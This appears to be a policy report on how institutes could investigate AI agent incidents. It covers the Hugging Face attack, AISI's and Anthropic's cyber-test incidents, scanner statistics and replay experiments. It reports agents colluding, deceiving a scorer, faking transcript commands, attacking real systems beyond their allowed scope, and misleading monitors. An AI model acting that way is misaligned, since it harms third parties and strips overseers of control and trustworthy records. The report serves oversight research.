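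| Broad | 95% | 3% | 19 of 20 | 1,200 | 2% | 203 hours |

The broad setting performs roughly as an institute might by running three similar scanners and reading every transcript that any of them flags. If the scanners' misses were independent, their combined recall would be 99.9 percent. The real figure is probably lower, because models often miss the same cases.

If the minister needs a list of every organisation affected, the broad setting is probably the right choice, even though the strict one looks best by the usual measures. The broad setting finds one more break-in than the original setting and requires another 133 hours of reading, which is less than a day's work for 20 specialists. An institute that could spare only three readers would need more than a week for the broad setting and might have to accept the original.

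AISI instead revised its cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms. That makes sense for measuring a common behaviour, because false alarms would inflate the measured rate. In a search for rare break-ins, people will read every flagged transcript anyway, so a missed case does more harm than a false alarm.

### Estimating the total before anyone has read the flags

On the first day, the institute may have 418 flags and no time to read them. Telling the minister there might be 418 break-ins would overstate the number about twentyfold. If the institute knows the scanner's error rates, it can correct the count.

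The correction uses specificity, the share of harmless transcripts that the scanner correctly leaves alone. In the example, this is 99 percent. The flags come from two sources. One is the true cases, of which the scanner flags a share equal to its recall. The other is the harmless transcripts, of which it flags a share equal to 1 minus its specificity. Solving for the share of true cases gives:

share of true cases = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

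The flag rate is 418 out of 40,000, or 0.01045. The calculation is then:

(0.01045 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00045 / 0.89 ≈ 0.0005

Multiplied by 40,000, this gives about 20 break-ins, which is the right answer.

The formula works this well only if the institute knows the error rates almost exactly. If it believed that the false-alarm rate was 0.9 percent instead of 1 percent, it would estimate 65 break-ins, and at 1.1 percent it would estimate minus 25. To measure the false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, it would need labels for about 38,000 harmless transcripts, which is nearly the whole archive. A validation set with 400 harmless transcripts and four false alarms is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3 to 2.5 percent.

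The formula is much more useful when the behaviour is common. AISI's monitor flagged 67 of GPT-5.4's 475 cyber runs for attempted cheating. If that monitor had the error rates in the example, the corrected rate would be 14.7 percent. Raising or lowering the false-alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points would change the result only to 14.6 or 14.8 percent.

For rare events, it is better to read the flagged transcripts and correct only for the cases the scanner missed. If people confirm 18 break-ins and the scanner's recall is 0.9, the institute can divide 18 by 0.9 to estimate a total of 20. The false-alarm rate no longer matters, but recall does, and it is hard to measure early in an incident, when there may be few known cases. If the scanner found nine out of ten known break-ins, its true recall could be as low as 0.56, and the total could be as high as 32.

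Dubois and colleagues suggest adding synthetic cases when real ones are scarce. An institute could insert artificial break-ins into old transcripts and see how many the scanner finds. But if the artificial break-ins are more obvious than real ones, the test will overstate the scanner's recall.

### Looking for what the scanner missed

Dubois and colleagues recommend reading a sample of the transcripts that the scanner did not flag to measure missed cases. This can reveal that a scanner misses a common behaviour, but when the behaviour is rare, finding no missed cases in the sample is weak evidence that the scanner catches it.

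Suppose investigators choose 300 of the 39,582 unflagged transcripts at random, read them all and find no break-ins. They can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the unflagged transcripts contain one. But 1 percent of 39,582 is about 400 missed cases, or 20 times the number of break-ins in the whole archive. If the scanner had missed 100 break-ins, a random sample of 300 would still include none of them about 47 percent of the time.

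Enlarging the random sample reduces the uncertainty only slowly. To rule out ten or more missed break-ins with the same confidence, investigators would have to read about 10,250 unflagged transcripts. At ten minutes each, this would take about 1,700 hours, and each transcript would probably take longer because the scanner has not cited any messages to start from.

Investigators can do better by sampling where a missed break-in is most likely. An agent cannot enter an outside computer without contacting it, so investigators could use network records to set aside every run without outside contact. If 2,000 unflagged transcripts remain and a random sample of 300 contains no break-ins, they could estimate that at most about 18 break-ins were missed. They could also remove runs that contacted only a site for software packages, but this could miss an attack made through the site itself, such as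 an agent uploading a malicious package.

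## How well did AI-assisted analysis work in the Hugging Face investigation?

The outside investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is probably the closest real test of what an institute would have to do in a crisis. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. They also had much less time than an institute searching its own archive, which can build a scanner and test it before relying on the results. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the incident and lists mistakes the investigators caught in their own analysis.

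### The incident

On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a program and submit a hidden flag as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them, mostly with impossible tasks, found a message board that one agent had set up inside OpenAI's systems. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it, so they started joint projects to deceive the scorer. On 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

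### More text than three people could read

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, though OpenAI kept the exact figures confidential. If the average was 5 million tokens, or roughly 3.75 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about six weeks of full-time work to read a single transcript. Four hours per transcript might be enough for a run on a cyber range, but it would be far too little here.

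The message board posed a different problem. It held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to share. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra explains that the agents wrote their messages as folder names, which have a character limit. The first message read "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent that wrote it wanted help with an impossible task, in which the faulty part of the program produced output that no other part used. A person could read the message in seconds but would need the agent's transcript to understand it.

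### How the investigators used the agents

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, for most of the work. It ran analysis agents, which search, classify and summarise evidence. An analysis agent could hand parts of a job to sub-agents, which could have their own sub-agents.

The investigators ran twelve scans of the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour. One looked for agents taking part in the attack, another for attempts to deceive people, and another for attempts to warn people about what was going on. The last of these shows how the method worked:

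1. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in portions small enough for the model to take in at once.
2. For each portion, it listed the most relevant entries, explained their context and rated each from 1 to 5 for importance. The investigators had written the rating rules with AI help.
3. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, and looked up parts of the transcripts they came from. Sometimes it told a sub-agent to read a whole transcript and answer questions about it.
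4. The analysis agent wrote a report on how common and how serious the behaviour was, with the most notable cases.
5. The investigators read the report and checked what they could by hand.

This scan produced ten hits, of which only three to six were real, a precision of 30 to 60 percent. The agent did not go on to warn anyone in any of them. Wijk and colleagues do not report the scan's recall.

To see how the agents had worked together, the investigators also had GPT-5.6 Sol pick out the most important messages that agents wrote and read in each portion. They then matched writers with readers. A related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the messages into 56 kinds of work. Terra didn't reliably distinguish attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with records, so the investigators merged the two groups.

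The investigators themselves read many messages and selected parts of many transcripts, but analysis agents had usually made the selection. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers about the incident and how OpenAI had put the data together.

### What the analysis cost

The investigators used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which pay for requests that software sends directly to a model. OpenAI gave them the credits. That is about $300 per transcript, whereas one scanner in AISI's 2025 study cost about 33 pence per transcript, but the investigation's transcripts were far longer and the investigators ran many more analyses on each. $400,000 is less than 1 percent of AISI's annual funding and about 4 percent of CAISI's reported budget.

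The investigators had more trouble getting enough processing speed than getting money. OpenAI first allowed them 40 million tokens a minute, then 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, one scan of all 1,300 would use 6.5 billion tokens. Twelve scans would take more than 32 hours at the original limit and just over three hours at the highest. The third visit lasted only two days, so the original limit would have left little time to follow up on the results.

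The model's safety filters also hindered the analysis at first, presumably because the transcripts were full of hacking. OpenAI then provided access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its filters for cyber activity, which the investigators call crucial. An institute would need to arrange both the higher limits and the unfiltered access before an incident, or it would lose days asking for them.

### Tracing messages and reconstructing times

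The AI investigators did well on two narrow tasks, but for much of the analysis, Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) is fair in describing them as unreliable.

The investigators needed to know whether their 1,300 transcripts covered all the agents involved. They drew 100 messages from the board at random and told an analysis agent to find the exact action that posted each one. It found the action for 93 messages. It linked another six to an agent without finding the action, in several cases because the transcript ended too early or a reset had erased part of it. One message remained unexplained.

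From this, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. Because some transcripts had gaps, they estimate that they could see slightly more than 90 percent of it. Finding 99 successes in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share just below 95 percent, but their set is very unlikely to be missing a large group of agents.

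The task suited an analysis agent because each message had a definite author. A person could also check a result quickly by opening the transcript at the action the agent cited.

The other task was to work out when the agents took each action. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for the steps in between. An analysis agent wrote a program to find places where the agent under investigation had seen the real time, for example by checking its computer's clock. The program then estimated the times of the other steps by assuming they were evenly spaced. If an agent saw that it was 10:00 and, 20 steps later, that it was 10:10, the program would assign 10:05 to the tenth step.

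To test the method, the investigators hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the estimate with the true value. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes. The remaining estimates, almost 280 of them, were further off, the worst by about nine hours.

These figures overstate the method's accuracy. Clock readings tend to come in clusters, so a hidden reading usually has others close by. The estimates may be off by hours where an agent went a long time without seeing a clock, or near the start or end of a transcript. OpenAI also supplied the correct times for 20 actions. The investigators' times were accurate to within seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen a clock, and to within a few minutes for the ten that fell between clock readings.

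A timing error of a few minutes hardly matters in a timeline of a five-day incident, but a larger one can mislead investigators about which agent learned from which. One analysis dated a case of record tampering to before the message board existed. The investigators think this was a mistake, possibly because the time was wrong.

Software also reassembled 4,489 of the files that agents had shared in fragments, although the investigators opened only a few of them. Text patterns, most of them written by analysis agents, worked less well where the agents under investigation had no fixed way of writing. One search for automatic messages that agents had set up to report on the scorer returned 351 matches, most of which the investigators expect to be false positives.

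### Errors in the data and the scans

Some of the errors were basic. While making an early figure, an analysis agent left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Such errors are hard to spot, because a chart can look normal even with half its data missing.

The scans also missed cases. Some agents had learned to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they ran. The first scan for deception did not detect this, and the investigators discovered it only when they followed up on that scan's results. They then added a scan for tampering, which led them to at least 96 affected transcripts, or about 7 percent of the set. This scan also missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways, including tampering by the agent that had founded the message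 board.

The investigators' definition of a behaviour could greatly change the result. The final scan estimated that at least 20 percent of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50 percent, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer. An institute that gave a minister either figure would have to explain what it had counted.

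Sloan makes a broader objection in *Digital pantograph*, that a model reading documents to answer a set of questions will answer those questions, whereas a person reading them also comes away with new ones. The late discovery of the tampering supports this. But the scans did sometimes find things they weren't designed to find. The scan for deleted messages found a communication channel between agents that the scan for such channels had missed. The investigators also had an agent search all the transcripts for anything interesting. It found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its other claims did not hold up.

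### Reports that were hard to use

The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages of reports, which were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Three of the twelve scans, on joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks, contributed little to the final analysis because the investigators had little time to read the results.

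The summaries could also understate the misconduct of the agents under investigation. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private project on Hugging Face and described the change as harmless. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

The investigators then had another analysis agent review the case. It suggested that the first agent might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board". This was the message board where other agents were helping with the attack, and Semafor points out that their approval was no reason to give the attacker the benefit of the doubt.

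Such a bias is worse than random error because it can push many summaries in the same direction. Wijk and colleagues often relied on these summaries for cases they had no time to read closely. They worry that their report may therefore be too charitable about the agents' reasoning, or make the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. The review also shows that asking another agent for a second opinion may not correct the bias.

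### How sure is the motive?

The investigators concluded that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, but part of their evidence is weak. Before the report came out, many people thought the agents were trying to steal the answers to their tasks, a mistake that Platformer acknowledged repeating.

Analysis agents examined 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants, and tagged each with one or more apparent reasons for joining. They tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When the analysis agents had to choose one main reason, they chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. The investigators did not have time to check these tags in detail, and they believe the two motives were often hard to separate.

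The messages are better evidence. They show that the agents could already produce the flag for any task before the attack began, and that they were worried about how the scorer would judge it. They had little need to steal answers, so the new account of the motive is probably right, even if the percentages are not.

### How the account changed as the data grew

The investigators received the data in stages, and their understanding changed considerably each time.

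| Visit | Transcripts | What they could establish | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | A first draft, without confident conclusions | Time with the full message board, and any assurance that the data was complete |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The main kinds of message, approximate times, and how agents reasoned about ethics | Most of the activity in the attack, and a clear view of how well the agents cooperated |
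| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The main joint projects, who organised them, and the tampering with transcripts | Slightly less than 10 percent of the activity on the board |

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things Cotra got wrong at the start. For example, she assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and that reports of agents leaving notes for one another might be garbled, and she expected the motive to be stealing answers. The investigators discovered the tampering only on their second-to-last day at OpenAI.

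The investigators learned other basic facts just as late. PHASEONE kept appearing in messages, and they took it for a stage in one of the joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually referring to one that had organised hundreds of others and sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while active. Greenblatt writes in a thread on X that they reached a decent understanding of many such points only on the final day.

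The investigators might never have received the larger set if they had not checked the smaller one, which held 285 transcripts. On the second visit, they took a random sample of 100 messages, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face. An analysis agent searched the 285 transcripts for the writers of those 15 messages and found three, which suggested that the set covered only about a fifth of the attack.

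OpenAI later searched more closely and traced six of the messages to their authors, so the analysis agent had missed half of them. OpenAI also repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack, and the results suggested that the original set held roughly 30 percent of the activity. The agent's estimate was poor, but it was right that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI then provided the larger set.

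Most of the later improvement, to 93 out of 100, probably came from the extra transcripts, since an agent cannot find an author whose transcript it does not have. Better instructions may also have helped. On the third visit, the investigators told the analysis agent to search exhaustively and to try other methods if it failed. The higher score therefore does not show that the tool had become several times more reliable.

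How OpenAI selected the transcripts probably also mattered. It had chosen the 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they may contain more about the attack than about the projects that led to it. For the larger set, OpenAI used a simple text search for the name of the message board. An institute in the same position should ask early for the transcripts of every agent that used the shared channel, whether or not the agent joined the attack.

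The process took four weeks, from the evening of 29 July to publication on 26 August. The investigators were on site for only six of those days and spent much of the rest waiting for data, revising the report and exchanging drafts with OpenAI. A minister who wanted an explanation after the first visit would have received the draft without confident conclusions. That draft would also have omitted the tampering, because nobody had found it yet.

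### Impossible without AI, but less certain with it

Wijk and colleagues conclude that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. This is hard to dispute for three people with six days, but a larger team could have done more by hand. If each message took 30 seconds, 20 specialists could read all 63,000 in just over three working days. They would see the scale of the cooperation, the plans for the attack and many of the agents' stated reasons. But they would often need the transcripts to understand what a message meant or to learn what its author did next.

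The investigators also concluded that they understand this incident less well than they would a simpler one that people could investigate by hand. They believe that a reasonable human researcher, with similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, written more useful reports, and been more honest about what was uncertain. Better instructions to the agents improved the results only somewhat.

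Nobody has investigated the incident by hand, so there is no independent account to measure the overall error rate against. The investigators tested the message tracing and the reconstructed times, but they don't report recall for most of the scans. They list the errors they happened to catch and expect there are others. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, but that report drew partly on this investigation, so agreement between the two is not fully independent confirmation.

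Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", the slang term for low-quality AI output. He believes that incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than AI models are getting better at explaining them. One investigation cannot establish that trend, but it does show that a model about as capable as the agents under investigation may still struggle to explain what they did. He suggests this is partly because one analysis agent can take in only a tiny fraction of the transcripts at a time, and may not be good at getting its sub-agents to analyse the rest.

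## What did searches of past test records find and miss?

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack knew from the start who had been attacked and when, but an institute may also have to look for incidents that nobody has noticed. In 2026, AISI and Anthropic each discovered that agents had attacked real targets during its cyber tests, and each searched its own records for more cases. AISI had an alarm to start from and only 122 runs to search. Anthropic had to search about 141,000 runs without an alarm, and its first search missed an incident.

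### AISI's alarm

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). They found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

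Over the following hours and days, AISI reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, using automated scans of the transcripts and manual analysis by experts. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. That agent researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve its code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The transcript should contain both the original and the edited versions, but investigators who looked only at GitHub might have seen just the edited one.

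Some of the evidence was spread over several transcripts. The iTnews article *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes how one agent deliberately leaked its GitHub login details so that other agents on the same test could use them. AISI found that later agents reused accounts left behind in this way. A scanner that reads one transcript at a time might find the leak in one run and a login in another, but someone would still have to connect the two.

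AISI published its findings about a week after the alert, along with a technical report that is 35 pages long, according to Out-Law. The incident report does not separate what software found from what staff found, so it is hard to tell how much the scans contributed. There were only 122 runs, so AISI's staff could have read every transcript themselves.

AISI also did not discover the incident through the scans. The activity began on 25 July, three days before the alert, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. If the agent had not used Tor, AISI might have found out only when staff reviewed the transcripts for publication.

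### An institute investigating itself

AISI designed, ran and investigated the test itself. This saved time because, unlike the Hugging Face investigators, it did not have to wait for a company to hand over the records. But AISI's own decisions were among the causes of what it was investigating. It gave the agents open internet access, ran the test with the developers' cyber filters switched off and did not tell the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope.

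AISI disclosed all of this and admitted that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models became more capable. That makes its account more credible, but outsiders still have to trust that AISI left nothing important out. In August, AISI was discussing the scope of an independent review with METR.

The incident also reduced AISI's capacity to do other work. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and several of its teams worked on improving security with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, that most evaluation activity could resume. If another serious incident had occurred in August, the government would have had to rely on an institute still dealing with this one.

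In August AISI also said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that might have gone unnoticed. By 26 October its blog had follow-up posts on security and the model's behaviour, but no separate post on the audit's results.

Such an audit is harder than reviewing 122 runs after an alarm. There are more records, and an outside connection is not a sign of trouble where AISI gave agents internet access on purpose. Even a proposed change to a GitHub project can be helpful or malicious, so a person or a model has to read the code and the messages around it.

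### Anthropic's first search

Anthropic had an easier sign to look for, because its agents were not supposed to have internet access. After the Hugging Face attack, it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, according to The Hacker News (2026). These were cyber evaluations in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic (2026) used an agentic search, in which AI agents do much of the searching, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly.

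On 30 July, 17 days after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents, Anthropic disclosed three incidents. In each, Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database.
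- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise, which had a similar name. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, but stopped when it realised that they were real.

The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of those runs, and the other two incidents each occurred in a single run. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic had not known about any of them.

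Anthropic could hardly have found these incidents so quickly without AI. If 20 specialists spent ten minutes on each transcript, they would need about 147 working days to read all 141,006. Ten minutes is also optimistic for these incidents, because the agent actively worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run.

### The incident outside the search

The first search missed a set of transcripts from test runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering files for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents. When Anthropic scanned these transcripts, it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. This was the oldest of the four incidents and the last to be found, about seven months after it happened.

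The original 141,000 transcripts did not include the one relevant to this incident, so a better model would not have found it by reading them more carefully. Anthropic found it because an outside investigation prompted staff to gather the records again. The Hugging Face investigators had exposed a similar gap at OpenAI by tracing messages on the agents' shared message board to the agents that wrote them. Anthropic's agents had each worked alone, so there was no such board to check against.

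An institute could also use network logs to list every test machine that connected to an outside address, then check that it has a transcript for each. It should not rely on the prompts or the planned settings to decide which runs to include. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the prompt stated that there was no internet access, so a list based on prompts would have left out those runs.

### Widening the search to 481 million transcripts

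After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It also added reinforcement learning environments, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and sub-agent logs.

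The first stage of the search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent of those searched, that contained signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts.

The first stage made the search far cheaper. AISI paid roughly 33 pence per transcript for one scanner in 2025. At that price, reading 9.2 million transcripts would cost about £3 million, while reading all 481 million would cost about £160 million, more than twice AISI's annual funding. Anthropic's costs were probably quite different, since many of its transcripts may be short and it used its own model, but the ratio between the two figures would be similar.

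The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence that Anthropic's archive does not hold dozens more incidents like these, but weaker evidence that it holds none. Finding all four known cases is compatible with a true recall as low as 40 percent. Anthropic also knew about all four before it ran the search, and all four came from cyber evaluations built by the same partner, so finding them is little evidence of how well the search would detect, for example, an agent misusing internet access during training. The result also does not rule out less serious cases.

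The first stage probably missed very few long break-ins, because an agent can hardly attack an outside system for ten hours without an address appearing somewhere in its transcript. A brief contact would be easier to miss. For instance, a command that installs a software package by name may not include an address, and the log may have cut off the output that does.

### How losses add up across the stages

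The second stage of a search cannot recover anything that the first leaves out. An incident has to be in the records, get through the filter and be recognised by the model that reads it. The recall of the whole search is therefore a product:

overall recall = coverage of the records × recall of the filter × recall of the reading model

Each rate applies only to the incidents left after the previous step. If the four known incidents were the only ones, Anthropic's first search covered 75 percent of them. The table starts with that figure, and the other percentages are assumptions.

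| Search | Coverage of the records | Recall of the filter | Recall of the reading model | Found out of 100 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 75% | 95% | 90% | 64 |
| With a better reading model | 75% | 95% | 99% | 71 |
| With more complete records | 95% | 95% | 90% | 81 |

In this example, making the records more complete helps more than twice as much as replacing a good model with a nearly perfect one. If coverage stayed at 75 percent, even a perfect filter and model would miss 25 incidents. The reading model still matters, and it can fail on a serious case. Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on the incidents and found that the monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because that model's reasoning misled them.

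Gaps in the records are also harder to notice than a scanner's false alarms, because someone has to read and dismiss those. A random sample would reveal little about the roughly 472 million transcripts that Anthropic's filter set aside. Artificial break-ins would test the filter better, especially if the agent in some of them never types out an address.

An institute could check for missing transcripts by comparing the ones it has with records kept for other reasons. For example, developers that charge for model use bill for every test, so an institute could look for tests that were billed but have no transcript. It could also keep a register of its tests that lists the model version, the internet access each machine actually had and where the transcript is stored. This is ordinary administrative work, but staff need to do it before an incident. If the records belong to a developer, the institute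 should ask how many transcripts exist and how the developer chose the ones it handed over.

### Anthropic's revised diagnosis

Anthropic also had to correct its explanation of the incidents. In July it attributed them to misconfigured test environments, as The Indian Express reported. It described them as closer to operational failures, and thought that Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic based this on Claude's written reasoning, which regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation.

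Anthropic published a different assessment on 9 September (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). By then it had read the models' reasoning more thoroughly, rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. It now identified two faults in the models. They interpreted evidence selectively to justify an action (biased reasoning), and they persisted with a task even when this could cause harm (recklessness).

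Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It said its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents promptly.

The first explanation did not fit all three incidents equally well. It came closest for the internal research model, which tested at length whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Mythos 5 also kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, but it did so despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but assumed it was allowed to attack the company because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. Anthropic could have found that problem by reading the transcript closely, without new experiments.

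The misconfiguration was still a cause, and Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. If the test environment was the whole problem, advisers could tell a minister to have it repaired. But similar attacks could happen wherever else safeguards are weak if the models also tend to explain away signs of harm. Anthropic considers this unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Even so, anyone who relied on Anthropic's first account had an incomplete explanation for almost six weeks.

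AISI was more cautious about its own incident, though it had similar evidence. In one passage, an agent judged GitHub to be "genuinely real" but, iTnews reports, apparently still treated the developers there as part of the test. AISI said in August that it could not be certain when the agent had understood that its actions were real, and that the evidence so far was mixed.

AISI published a fuller explanation on 23 October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in a simulation and studied the model's actions and its justifications for them. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), it never made the opposite mistake of wrongly arguing that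 they were real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other developers' models, though they were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

Because AISI was cautious, it had no early diagnosis to withdraw, but the fuller explanation took more than 12 weeks, and a minister would want something sooner. In the first days, an institute can report what the agent did and which systems it reached, because tool calls and server logs record both. It can also quote the model's stated reasons as evidence without claiming to know the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model even when its reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

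## Can AI research agents run the follow-up experiments?

Anthropic changed its diagnosis of the Mythos 5 attack partly because it had rerun parts of the incident while showing the model different evidence. Transcripts show what an agent did, but they are weaker evidence of why it did it or how likely it is to do it again. The right response depends on both. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, and perhaps only trying to make a program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it was deliberately evading oversight, it would get around the filter, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive measures.

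Experiments that can distinguish these cases involve a lot of routine computer work, such as rebuilding software environments and running hundreds of replays. Research agents, which design, run or write up experiments, can already do much of this work. They are worse at choosing what to test and at noticing when a result does not settle the question.

### What METR wants an inquiry to ask

In July 2026 METR proposed that developers log incidents involving agents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the questions METR wants answered.

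Some follow-up questions concern the misbehaviour itself. Investigators should establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how the agent's reasoning changed along the way. They should also find out whether the agent deceived people, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether several agents colluded. The remaining questions concern the cause: whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would deal with the cause.

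Investigators can answer many of the questions about the misbehaviour from records. But they need experiments to find out what the agent would have done in other circumstances, and to answer most questions about causes. METR therefore wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and use AI classifiers to search the training data. For the most thorough inquiries it suggests ablations, in which the developer removes part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

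METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner. An institute with a few days could complete only a narrow investigation, so it would have to choose its experiments carefully.

### Replaying the agent from a chosen point

The quickest experiment is resampling. Investigators cut the transcript shortly before the action they are studying, change something in the text and let the model continue. They do this many times, with and without the change, and compare how often the model takes the action. Anthropic used this method on three of its four incidents. When a replay lasted several turns, a Claude model simulated the computer systems' replies, and a model also graded the results.

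Anthropic replayed Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company with three different additions:

| What Anthropic added | Replays in which the model accessed the real company's systems | Replays in which it tried to change data, bypass a login or scan the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A domain record showing an established business | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the company's system prohibiting access | 23% | 2% |
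| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none. None of the original prompts had stated which systems the model was allowed to attack, so adding that information may be an easy precaution.

Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Anthropic replayed the point at which the model was about to commit to uploading a malicious software package, and added signs that the internet connection was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the connection might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still took actions outside the exercise in roughly 45 percent of replays, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped uploads by the original route. Even then, the model looked for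 a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of replays.

Reminding Mythos 5 of its limits stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so a rule stated once at the start might have had little effect by the end.

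Resampling can also show that a reassuring reading of the records is wrong. Anthropic replayed the moment when its internal research model recognised a real company and stopped. In replays of up to ten actions, the model backed off only 5.5 percent of the time. If each block of ten actions carried an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

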